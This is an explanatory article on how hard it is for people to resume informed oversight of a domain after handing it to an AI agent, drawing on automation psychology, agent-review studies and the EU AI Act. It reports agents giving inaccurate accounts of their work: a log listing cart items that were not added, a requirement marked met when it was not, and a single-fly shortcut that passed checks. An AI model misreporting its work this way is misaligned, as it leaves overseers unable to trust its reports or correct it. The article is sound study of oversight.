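# The rising cost of resuming oversight after delegating a domain to an AI agent

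## Delegation, oversight and the cost of taking a task back

Re-entry cost is the time, labour and risk involved when a person regains the ability to judge and direct an area of work independently after an AI agent has been running it. For example, a company gives an agent its bookkeeping or the maintenance of a program, and the people who used to do that work turn to other things. Later, a fault, an audit, a new law or doubt about the agent brings one of them back. That person still has the authority to take charge but may no longer know enough to use it well. Engineers and psychologists encountered this problem decades ago in automated factories and aircraft, and much of what is known about it comes from those settings.

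### AI agents and delegated domains

An AI agent is a software system that pursues a goal over many steps. Most current agents run on a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text and computer code. The agent makes a plan, uses tools such as a database or a web browser, checks the results and chooses its next step. Unlike a basic chatbot, which gives a single output in reply to a query, an agent carries out a series of steps without explicit programming or direct human involvement (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*). Many agents combine several model-driven parts, such as a planner, an executor and an evaluator, and these can obscure important information before any person sees a result.

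People can delegate a single task or a whole domain to such a system. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examines task delegation in about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's programming agent, between October 2025 and April 2026. In a typical session, people made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. Someone who works this way still knows the plan and remembers the recent state of the work. Anthropic also found that Claude did more work per instruction when the person had more expertise in the subject. Delegation therefore relies on knowledge that people may lose if they delegate for a long time.

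A domain is a bounded area of continuing work, such as a codebase or a company's accounts, that someone can hand over as a whole. Looking after billing is a domain, and correcting a rounding error in refunds is one task within it. An agent in charge of a domain finds the tasks as well as doing them, and it settles many questions that no person knew had come up. The delegation period is the time when the agent does the work and no person follows it closely. In practice, delegation is a matter of degree, since an owner who approves every change has delegated less than one who glances at a monthly summary.

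### Monitoring, stopping, taking over and resuming

Mitchell and colleagues define human oversight as the mechanisms through which people monitor, validate, intervene in or override what an automated system does. These acts require very different things from people.

Monitoring means watching the agent's actions, outputs or alarms for signs of trouble while it works. It needs steady attention, and Mitchell and colleagues describe how users who must approve one prompt after another stop looking closely at what they approve. Stopping the agent requires authority and a working switch, but not an understanding of the job. Taking over means doing the work oneself, starting from whatever state the agent left it in. Resuming informed oversight means regaining enough understanding to recognise when the agent is wrong, based on evidence other than the agent's own account, and then using that understanding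 to direct the work. The agent may still do most of the labour. Re-entry means either taking over or resuming informed oversight.

Stopping a model's output can be very fast. On 18 November 2026 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, published *Managing frontier AI risk*, an account of its safeguards from training to public release. One safeguard is Control Room, a central system that tracks the jobs in which models produce output on the company's research computers. According to OpenAI's page about the system, *Control Room*, it halts a job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause it. OpenAI designed the system to survive failures elsewhere in its infrastructure, and if Control Room itself breaks down, model output also stops.

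The 35 seconds are counted from the decision to halt, so they exclude the time a person or monitoring program takes to notice a problem. After the halt, someone still has to investigate which files the job changed, whether the changes were sound, and which of them were left half finished. The switch shortens that investigation only by preventing further changes in the meantime.

How disruptive a halt is also depends on the work. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) described automatic shutdown as the straightforward answer for industrial plants that are simple and cheap to shut down. An aircraft in the air, however, must be stabilised. A research experiment can often wait a week while people study it. Payroll is more like the aircraft, because employees expect to be paid on time even if no one understands the software.

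### Bainbridge's irony of automation

A five-page paper by Lisanne Bainbridge, then a psychologist at University College London, remains the usual starting point for this subject. She wrote mainly about process industries, in which operators control continuous physical processes, with some examples from flight decks. Her argument starts with designers who consider the human operator unreliable and try to remove the operator from the system. They automate what they know how to automate and leave the operator an arbitrary collection of duties, including stepping in when the automation fails.

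Operators need practice to step in well, and they get less of it when a process is automated. An experienced operator can move a process to a new setting smoothly with few adjustments, while an inexperienced one overshoots and corrects, so the output swings around the target. Bainbridge pointed out that physical skills deteriorate without use, especially the sense of how much to adjust and when. A former expert who has spent a long time watching the automation may therefore have become an inexperienced operator, who will also struggle to tell whether an odd reading comes from a fault in the plant or from a clumsy correction.

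Knowledge fades in a similar way, since people retrieve most easily what they use often. Bainbridge held that people develop working knowledge of a process only by using that knowledge and seeing the results. Classroom teaching without practical exercises does not replace this practice. She worried that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations of operators would lack those skills.

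The operator also lacks current information. Someone actively controlling a process keeps a mental picture of it, which consists more of predictions and decisions already made than of raw readings, and which takes time to form. Bainbridge reported that manual operators, whose skill and knowledge of the plant were intact, might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who must act immediately after a failure does not have that time and can decide only on minimal information.

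Meanwhile the job has become harder, because when an operator has to take over, something has probably gone wrong and the situation calls for unusual actions. The operator then needs more skill and a lighter workload than average, but automation tends to have the opposite effect. Bainbridge's last irony was that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need an operator to intervene, may require the greatest investment in operator training.

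Watching the automation attentively does not solve the problem. Bainbridge cited vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happened. And however attentive the monitor is, no person can check decisions as they happen when the computer weighs more factors than a person can, and does so faster. The monitor can judge only whether the results look acceptable. If the plant owners installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough for the job, it is unclear how reliable the monitor's judgement of the results is.

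The argument has held up well. Some thirty years later, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a critical reflection with case studies from three fields, found that technology had become faster and more reliable but the ironies remained. It also described a new irony in cloud computing, where cheap resources let developers bypass company procedures and so build less dependable systems. Mitchell and colleagues apply the argument to AI agents, claiming that extended use of agents degrades the abilities needed to oversee them. However, their paper is a position paper, and they describe the evidence on agents specifically as emerging.

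Taking back a delegated domain is harder than taking over a plant in one way and easier in another. Bainbridge's operators sat in front of a plant whose basic design stayed the same while their skills faded. An agent that maintains software keeps rewriting what its owner once understood, and the owner may not be monitoring the work at all. But many returns to a delegated domain are not emergencies. Bainbridge observed that people can be impressive problem solvers when they have no time pressure, and an owner who can set aside a month to relearn the accounts is much better placed than an operator facing a runaway reaction.

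### The four parts of re-entry cost

Bainbridge's account already contains three separate losses: skill, knowledge of the plant and knowledge of its present state. An organisation can also lose the colleagues who knew the work. Re-entry cost thus has four parts:

- The current situation: what is happening in the domain now, what it means and what is likely to follow. Researchers on automation call a grasp of these things situation awareness.
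- System knowledge: how this particular system works, how its parts interact and why its makers chose to build it that way.
- Skill: the trained ability to do work of this kind, or to judge it when someone else does it.
- People: the colleagues who knew the domain, and the shared routines through which they passed that knowledge on.

A person can lack one of these and have the others. The plant operator who arrives early for a shift needs only to learn the current situation. A skilled accountant in the first week at a new firm must still learn the firm's systems and find out whom to ask.

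The parts also fade and recover at different speeds. In *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance*, Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) propose a theory of what they too call re-entry. In their theory, a person must actively re-enter, because switching off the assistance does not bring re-entry about. They distinguish a person's readiness to think and decide, which changes over minutes or hours, from competence, which erodes over weeks to years. An hour with the material may restore readiness, but it will not rebuild lost competence. They warn that an interface that restores only readiness could give people "the experience of agency without its substance".

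A hypothetical software firm with a few thousand subscribers hands its billing system to an AI agent. Until then, one engineer had maintained the code, and a bookkeeper had known why certain customers paid unusual prices.

When the engineer comes back after a week, she does not know which payments failed overnight, or that the agent is halfway through moving customers to a new price list. She has lost track of the current situation, but she knows where to look and understands what she finds.

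Suppose instead that she stays away for three months. The agent has rewritten the calculation for part-month charges, connected a second payment provider and added special rules for about forty accounts. A customer complains of a double charge. The engineer can see both charges, but she cannot tell whether the rule behind them is a mistake or a deliberate fix for an earlier problem. She has also lost system knowledge, because her understanding of the system is out of date.

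After two years without tracing a payment fault by hand, she has lost part of her skill. She works slowly and no longer trusts her sense that a ledger looks wrong. The bookkeeper has also left, and no one else remembers what the firm promised its oldest customers. At each of these three moments she could have stopped the agent with the same click, but the invoices would have stopped going out until she knew enough to send them.

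The dates are illustrative. A fast agent could make the engineer's knowledge of the system outdated within two weeks, and a bookkeeper can resign in the first week. The example also doesn't show whether the total cost rises steadily, accelerates or levels off.

### How much work AI does in 2026

The best public figures come from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models and uses them heavily. Its October 2026 stock-market filing said that Claude made over 90% of the company's code contributions in September, as LeMagIT reported in *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026). The share was 80% in June, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The same article cites a finding by METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, that the length of tasks AI can reliably complete alone has been doubling about every four months.

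In September 2026, Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which proposes ways to track how much AI research AI itself performs and how well people oversee the agents involved. The company estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% six months earlier. Campbell (2026) reported the 26% figure for the news site Engadget in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*.

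Neither number measures how many domains people have delegated. An engineer who directs Claude and reviews its code every day has given up the typing and perhaps little else, and Anthropic based the 26% on its own models' ratings of work that people still supervised. The figures do show how quickly AI can take over the execution of skilled work at one company, which makes delegating whole domains there easier to imagine than it was a year ago. In a company report quoted by Winsome Marketing, an Anthropic employee wrote that on some days "everything breaks and I don't understand why", which suggests that some staff already feel removed from the work. This single remark doesn't show how common the experience is or how long the employee took to catch up.

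Few studies have directly measured how hard it is for people to catch up on a domain after months of delegating it to an AI agent. Most of the evidence comes from other fields: industrial control, aviation, automated driving, medicine, software teams that don't use agents, and organisations that lost experienced staff. Margondai and colleagues, who survey findings of this kind from navigation to colonoscopy, call the pattern "convergent rather than conclusive", partly because several of the studies are correlational and cannot fully rule out reverse causation. Each field also covers only part of the problem. For example, a driver who takes back the wheel after ten minutes has lost track of the traffic but still knows how to drive, and the car works as it did before.

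## What counts as an independent understanding

How much work it takes to return to a delegated domain depends on how much the returning person has to understand. An engineer who only wants to pause a billing agent may need a minute, while one who wants to rebuild the billing system by hand may need a year. Informed oversight falls between these and requires an independent understanding, which is enough knowledge to tell when the agent is wrong without relying on the agent's own account. People can know a system well in other ways that help much less with oversight.

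### Operating, predicting, explaining and finding faults

Operating a system means getting it to do things, such as starting a billing run or issuing a refund. Predicting means saying in advance what it will do, such as how much it will charge a customer who changes plans mid-month. Explaining means saying which rule produces that charge and why the firm adopted it. Finding a fault means noticing that a charge is wrong and tracing the cause.

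People often have some of these abilities without the others. Most drivers can operate a car without being able to explain the gearbox. A support worker who has seen hundreds of invoices may predict the next one accurately without knowing how the software calculates it. An engineer may perfectly explain the design as it stood two years ago, unaware that the agent has replaced it. Someone who has learned that the agent charges resellers twice every January can predict the double charge, but she won't recognise it as a fault unless she also knows that resellers should pay once.

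Oversight depends most on finding faults, because an overseer who cannot tell a wrong result from a right one has no basis for approving, correcting or stopping anything. To find faults, the overseer must be able to predict roughly what the result should be and explain the work well enough to judge whether a repair will hold. The overseer also needs a standard of correct work from outside the agent, such as a contract, a tax rule or a bank statement. Skill in operating the system matters least, provided the overseer can stop and redirect the agent, although taking over the work demands much more.

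### Three overseers

Suppose the billing engineer returns after three months and reads only the agent's summary of what it did. She can describe the new system fluently and spot contradictions within the summary or claims that conflict with what she already knows. But if the agent never detected that it was charging some customers twice, the summary will omit the problem and she won't know about it. Even if every sentence of the summary is true, she lacks an independent understanding because she would have believed it just as readily if it were false.

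A colleague might ask a second AI to explain the first one's work. If the second AI only restates the agent's summary more clearly, he is still relying on the agent's account. But if it compares the ledger with the payment provider's records and points him to eleven double charges, he can check those charges in the records himself. He then understands that fault independently, even though an AI found it. The case is harder when the second AI has examined good evidence but he takes its word for what the evidence shows. He then has a second opinion, which has some value, but he cannot tell which system is right if the two disagree.

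The firm's finance manager cannot program, but he knows that charges tend to go wrong when a customer changes plan or currency, and he checks such cases against the bank statements. He has an independent understanding of faults of this kind because he can use outside evidence to find them and say what needs correcting, even though he could not do the agent's work himself. But an agent that has rewritten the system may fail in ways he has never seen, and he could miss those faults. If he could predict only that some charges would be wrong, without being able to identify them, he would have reason to worry but little basis for correcting the agent's work.

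### A proposed minimum

Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Centric AI Requires a Minimum Viable Level of Human Understanding*, try to define how much understanding an overseer must keep. They start from what they call the capability–comprehension gap, in which people perform better with AI help while their own grasp of the task gets worse, and nobody notices the loss as long as the AI keeps working. They argue that the gap arises because an AI that delivers a finished result removes the steps at which people used to state assumptions, try awkward cases and argue about trade-offs, and because people stop checking sooner when an answer sounds right.

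Lin and colleagues' "Cognitive Integrity Threshold" is the least understanding with which a person in a given role can still oversee the work. It consists of three capacities. Verification is the ability to show that an output is wrong, not just sense that it looks odd. Reconstruction is the ability to rebuild the reasoning behind a result under time pressure and without an automated summary. Boundary awareness is the ability to recognise that evidence is missing or the risk is too high, and to halt the work or refer it to someone else. Lin and colleagues hold that strength in one capacity cannot make up for weakness in another. A person below the threshold still approves work, but the approval no longer provides any oversight.

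Independent understanding does not require the skill to do the work by hand. A developer need not remember a programming language's syntax, but must be able to reason about how the system can fail and about its invariants, the conditions that should always hold, such as every payment matching an invoice. The line is harder to draw in medicine. Lin and colleagues write that doctors need not be able to diagnose patients without AI, yet one of their proposed tests has doctors list, unaided, the conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms. Compiling this list, called a differential, is a large part of diagnosis. In some domains, then, regaining the ability to judge the work may take almost as much effort as regaining the ability to do it.

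Lin and colleagues also argue that oversight tends to collapse abruptly, because routine cases require little understanding and then an anomaly requires a lot at once. This plausibly explains why the loss is discovered suddenly, but it doesn't show that the understanding itself disappears suddenly, and their position paper presents no data on the question. An engineer's understanding might instead decline gradually, so that she catches nine faults in ten one year, seven the next and four the year after. Her firm could still choose a minimum score, much as licensing authorities set a pass mark for drivers even though driving ability has no natural cut-off.

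Whether anyone can measure the threshold depends on the tests. Lin and colleagues suggest asking software engineers to diagnose a planted bug or identify the cause of a past incident, and asking doctors to review medical charts that contain planted errors. People must take these tests without AI help, because the aim is to learn what they can do when the AI is absent, late or itself in dispute. In ordinary work they may use any tools they like.

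Planted faults would at least let a firm measure the share of faults a person finds and the time it takes. They could even measure re-entry cost directly, as the hours a returning engineer has to study before she passes. But the paper sets no pass mark, and it leaves to future research which kinds of understanding matter for oversight and which ones automation erodes. The threshold's proponents answer the objection that it is too abstract by saying they made it abstract so that each domain could fill in the details. A firm using the threshold must therefore decide for itself which faults to plant and how many an overseer may miss. It will also tend to plant the kinds of fault it has already thought of.

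### Experiments on reviewing an agent's work

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of people in a position much like that of an overseer who relies on the agent's account. Each study had twelve participants, all employees of a large technology firm who had some experience of agents. They reviewed the work of Magentic-UI, an experimental agent that operates a web browser, runs code and handles files. Its users see a trace, a record containing the plan, a description of each action, summaries and screenshots.

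In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once and could correct the agent as it worked. Excluding runs that hit technical problems or ran out of time, person and agent together got one of nine pizza orders wrong, five of ten lists of tuna recipes, and ten of twelve calculations of what a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. In six of the aquarium runs, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three of the participants noticed, but none of them reached the correct answer. In the failed pizza order, the participant believed the log, which listed three items as added to the cart, but the cart in the browser held only two. Another participant said that after missing a point in the trace, "it's hard for me to go back".

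In the second study, the researchers prepared three shorter displays by hand and asked people to imagine returning to a finished task. The flowchart showed the sequence of the agent's actions. The citation display gave the answer with a justification linked to screenshots. The specification display listed the requirements the answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made. Two of the three answers in each display were wrong.

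| Display | Wrong answers judged correctly | All answers judged correctly | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 57% | 391 seconds |
| Citation | 52% | 63% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 65% | 77% | 525 seconds |

Each display was used with different tasks, so differences in difficulty may explain some of the gap. The participants' written reasons are more informative. Those who accepted a wrong answer often did so because the agent's steps looked reasonable, and one wrote, "I think I could follow a similar process as it did". A sensible plan is weak evidence that the agent carried out each step properly. Hiding the process did not solve the problem. Some people found the specification confusing without it and went back to the full trace more often than with the other displays.

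The third study tested a new interface that linked the requirements and assumptions to the relevant places in the trace. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, half of them wrong, using the new interface for four and the ordinary trace for the other four. They had about five minutes per answer and could search the web freely. Accuracy was 77% with the new interface and 73% with the ordinary trace, a difference of two judgements out of 48. When participants correctly rejected a wrong answer, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new interface and 271 with the ordinary trace. When they wrongly accepted one, they were more confident with the new interface, averaging 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6. These estimates are rough because there were so few participants. The range of plausible values for the time saving includes zero, and the range for the rise in confidence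 only just excludes it.

The interface's design is a likely cause of the false confidence. It put a green tick beside each requirement that the agent described as met in its trace, including those it had not met. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that these ticks contributed. Reviewers could get to the agent's account faster, but the evidence against it was no easier to find than before. Many also checked the parts with clear answers, such as the arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere. Free access to the web may have narrowed the difference in accuracy, because many participants redid the task themselves.

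These tasks were small, and the reviewers had not been away for long. The last two studies used runs by OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5, which newer models have since overtaken, so the agents' error rates are weak evidence about agents in late 2026. The difficulty of reviewing a plausible trace is more likely to persist. Three months of changes to a billing system would produce a far longer trace than a pizza order, and few overseers could check them by redoing all the work.

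### Auditing, monitoring and steering in a biology laboratory

Reviewers with deep knowledge of their field know how the work ought to go, which the participants in those studies often did not. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report for the research institute Data & Society, describes such reviewers in a computational biology laboratory. The team there gives ordinary research tasks to agents, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, to see whether the agents complete them in a way scientists would accept. The fieldwork produced detailed cases but no error rates.

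One task used video of fruit flies exposed to a small light that went on and off. The agent had to calculate each fly's average speed with the light on and with it off, then average across the flies. Its final numbers fell within the permitted margin, so the team at first counted the run as a success. They discovered only when they reviewed the procedure that the agent had used a single fly to represent the whole group, and that this fly's speed happened to be close to the average. An overseer who knew only the correct answer would have accepted this work, though the same shortcut could have given a badly wrong result with other flies.

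Auditing of this kind happens after the work is finished, when the harm may already have occurred. Monitoring during the work is harder because the overseer has to interpret events as they happen. To check a task on leg movements, the lead researcher, whom Passi and Singh call Ryo, used a simple plot of the positions of a fly's left and right front legs. The legs alternate when a fly walks, so one line should rise as the other falls. If they don't, something has gone wrong earlier in the analysis. The check is quick and relies on a fact about flies that Ryo did not get from the agent. But it can miss errors. Two of the programming languages involved start numbering lists differently, one at zero and the other at one. If an agent overlooks this, every label shifts by one video frame, and the plot still looks plausible.

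Steering means setting limits and giving guidance before the agent starts. The team disagreed about how much of the method to put in the instructions. Short instructions left the agent to make its own assumptions, while long ones risked handing it the solution and took the scientists more effort to write. In one small trial, the agent did slightly worse with the short version, but the long version cost more to run. Steering therefore depends on knowledge that an overseer may have lost during a long absence, such as how to recognise the shortcuts the agent should be forbidden to take.

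Passi and Singh conclude that effective oversight requires knowing the system, observing what it does, controlling its behaviour and intervening in time. They criticise developers for concentrating on intervention, in the form of pause buttons and approval prompts, although a pause button is useful only if the overseer can tell when to use it.

### The reliability of an agent's own account

An agent's account may leave out what matters. A summary has to omit most of what happened, and the model that writes it also selects what to include. It may not mention sources the agent never opened, or assumptions the agent did not treat as choices. In the aquarium task, the agent assumed that the family did not live in Washington State, where residents pay a different price, and only two participants noticed this assumption. In systems with several agents, one agent can also pass incomplete information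 to the next.

Accounts can also be false without any apparent intention to deceive, as the pizza log was. When a user asks a language model why it did something, the model generates new text, which may be a plausible story about its behaviour rather than a record of what caused it. Passi and Singh describe such explanations as often inaccurate, incomplete or deceptive in ways that are hard to detect, and consider them a poor substitute for an audit.

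Overseers mostly don't have to take the agent's word. They can consult raw logs, run tests or ask a separate AI to check the work, and each method would have caught at least one of the errors above. The contents of the shopping cart contradicted the pizza log. A test that compared the agent's intermediate results fly by fly would have exposed the single-fly shortcut, and a separate AI could probably have found it by reading the code.

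Each method has limits too. Raw logs are independent only where something other than the agent produced them, such as the shop's website or the bank. They are also long. Passi and Singh cite a system of five agents that exchanged 90 messages to work out which two birthplaces of US presidents lie farthest apart from west to east, producing a log of 7,230 words. Designers therefore have to decide which records an agent should keep. Tests check only what their writers thought to specify, and the laboratory's own test had accepted the single-fly result. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that a separate AI could track whether an agent has met its requirements, but add that researchers would have to evaluate how well this supports people. An AI built on a similar model might miss the same errors as the agent.

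These checks can greatly reduce what a returning person has to read, but an organisation still needs someone who knows what to test for and can settle a disagreement between two systems, unless it decides to replace its human overseers with AI altogether.

### What Article 14 requires of overseers

The European Union's AI Act legally requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those employers use to screen job applicants. Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa already enforce similar but less specific rules, according to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025). The paper also examines how to decide when oversight is effective, a term the Act uses without setting a measurable standard.

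The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires providers, the companies that supply such systems, to enable overseers to do the following, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it well enough to detect and address anomalies
- remain aware that people tend to rely too much on automated output
- interpret the output correctly
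- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system in a safe state.

Most of this concerns the AI system, not the domain it works in. A person could know an agent's general weaknesses well but know very little about the accounts it has been keeping for a year. Detecting anomalies and interpreting output depend on some knowledge of the domain, but the article doesn't specify how much or require evidence from outside the system. Many delegated domains also fall outside the article's scope. A billing agent at a small software firm, for example, would probably not count as high-risk.

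None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start taking effect on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that came into force six days earlier postponed them, according to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). Under that law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the duties apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate. Systems on the market before the relevant date are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

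Article 14 does not require anyone to maintain an overseer's ability. The closest requirement, on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, is that deployers (the organisations that use the systems) assign oversight to people who "have the necessary competence, training and authority". A regulator could read "have" as a continuing condition, which would disqualify someone who has lost the competence. But the article does not require retesting or refresher training that would reveal the loss. The Digital Omnibus also weakened a separate duty concerning staff's general knowledge of AI. Organisations must now support its development, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level.

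Article 26 requires deployers to keep the automatic logs they control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. If an organisation judges six months suitable and no other law requires longer, a person who returns after a year may find that it has lawfully deleted the first six months of logs.

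## Losing awareness of the current situation

Logs matter to a returning overseer because they record what happened in the domain while she was away. Most automation researchers follow the engineer Mica Endsley in dividing situation awareness into three levels: perceiving events, understanding them and predicting what comes next.

In the billing example, the engineer reaches the first level when she sees that sixty payments failed overnight. She reaches the second when she works out that all sixty went through the new payment provider and that one bank refused them, so the customers are not short of money. She reaches the third when she foresees that the system will suspend those accounts on Friday unless someone changes the rule. Each level depends on the one before, but a person can see every failed payment without knowing what connects them.

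Researchers often measure situation awareness by pausing a simulation without warning, blanking the screens and asking participants about its current state. They then compare the answers with its actual state. This method measures what people know at that moment, before they can look anything up. It also interrupts the work, which makes it awkward to use with professional crews.

People perform worse when they must take over from automation they were not actively working with. This is called the out-of-the-loop problem, and the usual explanation is low situation awareness. Slides by SA Technologies, Endsley's company, divide the difficulty into detecting that the system has failed and understanding its state. The slides also cover the state of the automation itself, which people can misjudge even when they are at the controls. One example is the Airbus A320 that crashed while approaching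 Strasbourg in 1992. The crew may have set a descent of 3,300 feet per minute when they meant an angle of 3.3 degrees.

### Why awareness drops

Researchers have proposed several causes of this loss of awareness, and each would need a different remedy. The simplest is that people are bad at watching something that rarely changes, as Bainbridge had already noted. Shorter shifts or better alarms might help.

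Trust is a separate problem, because a person who trusts the automation may be fully alert and still choose not to check it. This choice is often sensible. If an agent has handled 5,000 refunds correctly, checking the next one seems like a waste of time. But the run of correct refunds is longest just before the first mistake, so that is when checking seems least worthwhile. Researchers call this behavior "complacency" when it is harmful.

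Automation can also change the feedback people get. An engineer who handles refunds herself reads the complaints that come with them, so she learns early when a new price list confuses customers. Once an agent answers the complaints, she stops hearing about them, even if nobody meant to keep them from her.

The last explanation is that people do less with the information they still receive. Someone choosing a route compares the distances, estimates the delays and commits to an answer, while someone watching a computer choose can read the same figures without doing any of this. Psychologists have found that people remember material better when they generate it themselves than when they only read it, and passive monitoring may weaken understanding in a similar way. If so, telling people to pay closer attention will not help much, because they are already looking at the right information.

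### What happened when a navigation aid failed

Endsley and Esin Kiris tested these ideas in 1995 with a navigation task, in which people made decisions about a car journey. An expert system, a program that draws on stored knowledge to recommend decisions, could help them. The experiment compared five arrangements:

- the person decided without help
- the system recommended an option and the person chose
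- the system chose an option and carried it out if the person agreed
- the system carried out its choice unless the person objected
- the system decided and acted alone.

Endsley and Kiris measured how quickly people made decisions, and how well they understood the situation, after an expert system failed and they had to decide for themselves. People who had relied on full automation were slower than those who had worked by hand, and their slower decisions were associated with lower situation awareness. People who had kept some part in the decisions lost less awareness.

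Endsley and Kiris attributed the loss of awareness to passive processing because participants using automation could still report the basic facts but were worse at saying what those facts meant for the journey. If wandering attention were the cause, they should have missed some of the facts too.

This reasoning counts against poor vigilance more than against trust, because a person who trusts the system might read all the figures and see no reason to interpret them. Trust and passive processing are hard to separate as explanations, since trust may be what makes people process information passively. The task was also a laboratory exercise in which making a route decision a few seconds late had no serious consequences.

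The finding fits the later experiments in which people reviewed an AI agent's trace and accepted wrong answers because the steps looked reasonable. Those reviewers had the information in front of them too. They might have noticed more if they had first stated what they expected the agent to find.

### Which parts of the work the person keeps

*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999) divided the work more finely, into monitoring the displays, generating options, selecting one and implementing it. A person, a computer or both could perform each function. Thirty people worked on a simulated control task with these functions assigned in various ways, and the automation failed several times.

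People gained most from automating implementation while everything worked, but when the automation failed, having been removed from implementation made their recovery worse. When a person and a computer generated options together, they did significantly worse than either did alone.

Letting the computer select the option lowered workload and raised situation awareness, although overall performance improved only slightly. This seems to conflict with the navigation experiment, in which people who kept part of the decision understood more. The difference may be due to the tasks, since in a control task that keeps changing, a person who does not have to choose has more time to follow events. Endsley has since argued that this benefit disappears when other tasks compete for attention, as they nearly always do for someone who has delegated a domain to work on something else.

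The experiment also suggests that a person may know what is happening and still recover slowly after a period without carrying out any actions. Anthropic found that people in Claude Code sessions left most of the implementation to the agent. Endsley and Kaber's results suggest that this division of labour would bring large everyday gains but make recovery difficult when the agent fails. However, their experiment tested thirty people on a simulated control task, which is weak evidence for a prediction about software teams.

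### Eighteen experiments combined

In 2014, Linda Onnasch and three colleagues combined 18 experiments in a meta-analysis to see how results changed with the degree of automation. The degree depends on how much of the work the automation does and how close it comes to taking action. Billing software that only flags odd invoices has a low degree of automation. The degree rises as the software also works out what went wrong, then recommends a refund, and finally issues the refund itself.

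The experiments measured such different things that the researchers could not average the raw results. Instead, they ranked the conditions within each experiment, giving conditions the same rank when their difference was not statistically significant. They then calculated a correlation for each experiment, on a scale from −1 to +1, and averaged the correlations.

| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
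|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after a return to manual work | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Perceived workload | 12 | −0.24 |

As the degree of automation rose, people and automation together did better in routine work, and people felt their workload was lower. But people did worse when the automation failed and they had to do the job by hand. Onnasch and her colleagues call this the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder.

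The meta-analysis also found that the damage grows when automation goes from analysing information to selecting an action. In the six experiments that crossed this boundary, the correlation was +0.68 with routine performance and −0.90 with manual performance after a failure. The second correlation is weaker evidence than it appears, because only two of the six experiments measured a return to manual work, and both came from the research group of one of the meta-analysis's authors. The boundary is plausible, given what is known about generating answers oneself, but it needs more evidence.

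The main result also has weaknesses. The researchers tested only for effects in the direction they expected, which is defensible when theory predicts a direction. But in a two-sided test, neither the drop in manual performance nor the drop in situation awareness would have been significant at the usual 5% level, while the gain in routine performance easily would have been. Five experiments found a loss of situation awareness, four found no effect and two found a gain. In some experiments, people were not asked what they knew. For those, the researchers counted certain mistakes, such as following bad advice, as signs of lost awareness, so the meta-analysis could not show that lost awareness had caused the mistakes.

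The meta-analysis found no threshold below which automation was free of risk, although earlier work, including the navigation experiment, had suggested that a medium level might preserve awareness with few drawbacks. The meta-analysis supports the more modest recommendation that people who may have to take over should keep some part in choosing and carrying out actions.

All but four of the experiments used students as participants. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues acknowledged in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020) that the lack of real operators in complex settings was an obvious drawback, and explained that few such data had existed at the time. They were replying to two researchers who had set out to provide data of that kind.

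### The nuclear simulator dispute

In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning questioned whether the existing data could guide the design of complex workplaces. They then reported their own test in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020). Licensed operating crews worked in a full-scope nuclear simulator, which reproduces a plant's whole control room. A computerised system helped them carry out operating procedures, either leaving the steps to the crew or automating them to one of three degrees.

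Eight crews worked under all four conditions. In each scenario, they first spent about half an hour testing the plant's pressure relief system. When one relief valve stuck open, the automated procedure could not continue, and the crew had to close a second valve to block the flow. A further disturbance and then an automatic reactor shutdown exposed the same fault again. The lumberjack effect predicts that crews with more automation would know less about the situation and cope worse. But Jamieson and Skraaning found that situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, and they found no effect on workload or on how well crews dealt with the fault.

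Wickens and colleagues replied that the study had not properly tested the effect, partly because the valve broke while the procedure system kept working as designed. A proper test would have removed the procedure system or made it give wrong advice. A reliable support system may well help a crew deal with a broken valve, so the lack of harm is unsurprising.

The answer depends on what counts as an automation failure. Skraaning and Jamieson (2024), in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, review three aviation safety events to argue that researchers often define the term too narrowly. Endsley, who criticises the nuclear study on most other points, agrees that many real failures involve a fault that leaves automation unable to continue. In a delegated domain, some faults would stop the agent and others would leave it running but making mistakes. A payment provider's outage, for example,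 may stop a billing agent and leave the engineer to deal with the problem. The nuclear result offers some reassurance about cases like that, but very little about an agent that charges customers twice and shows no sign of a fault, because no crew in the study had to discover that its procedure system was wrong.

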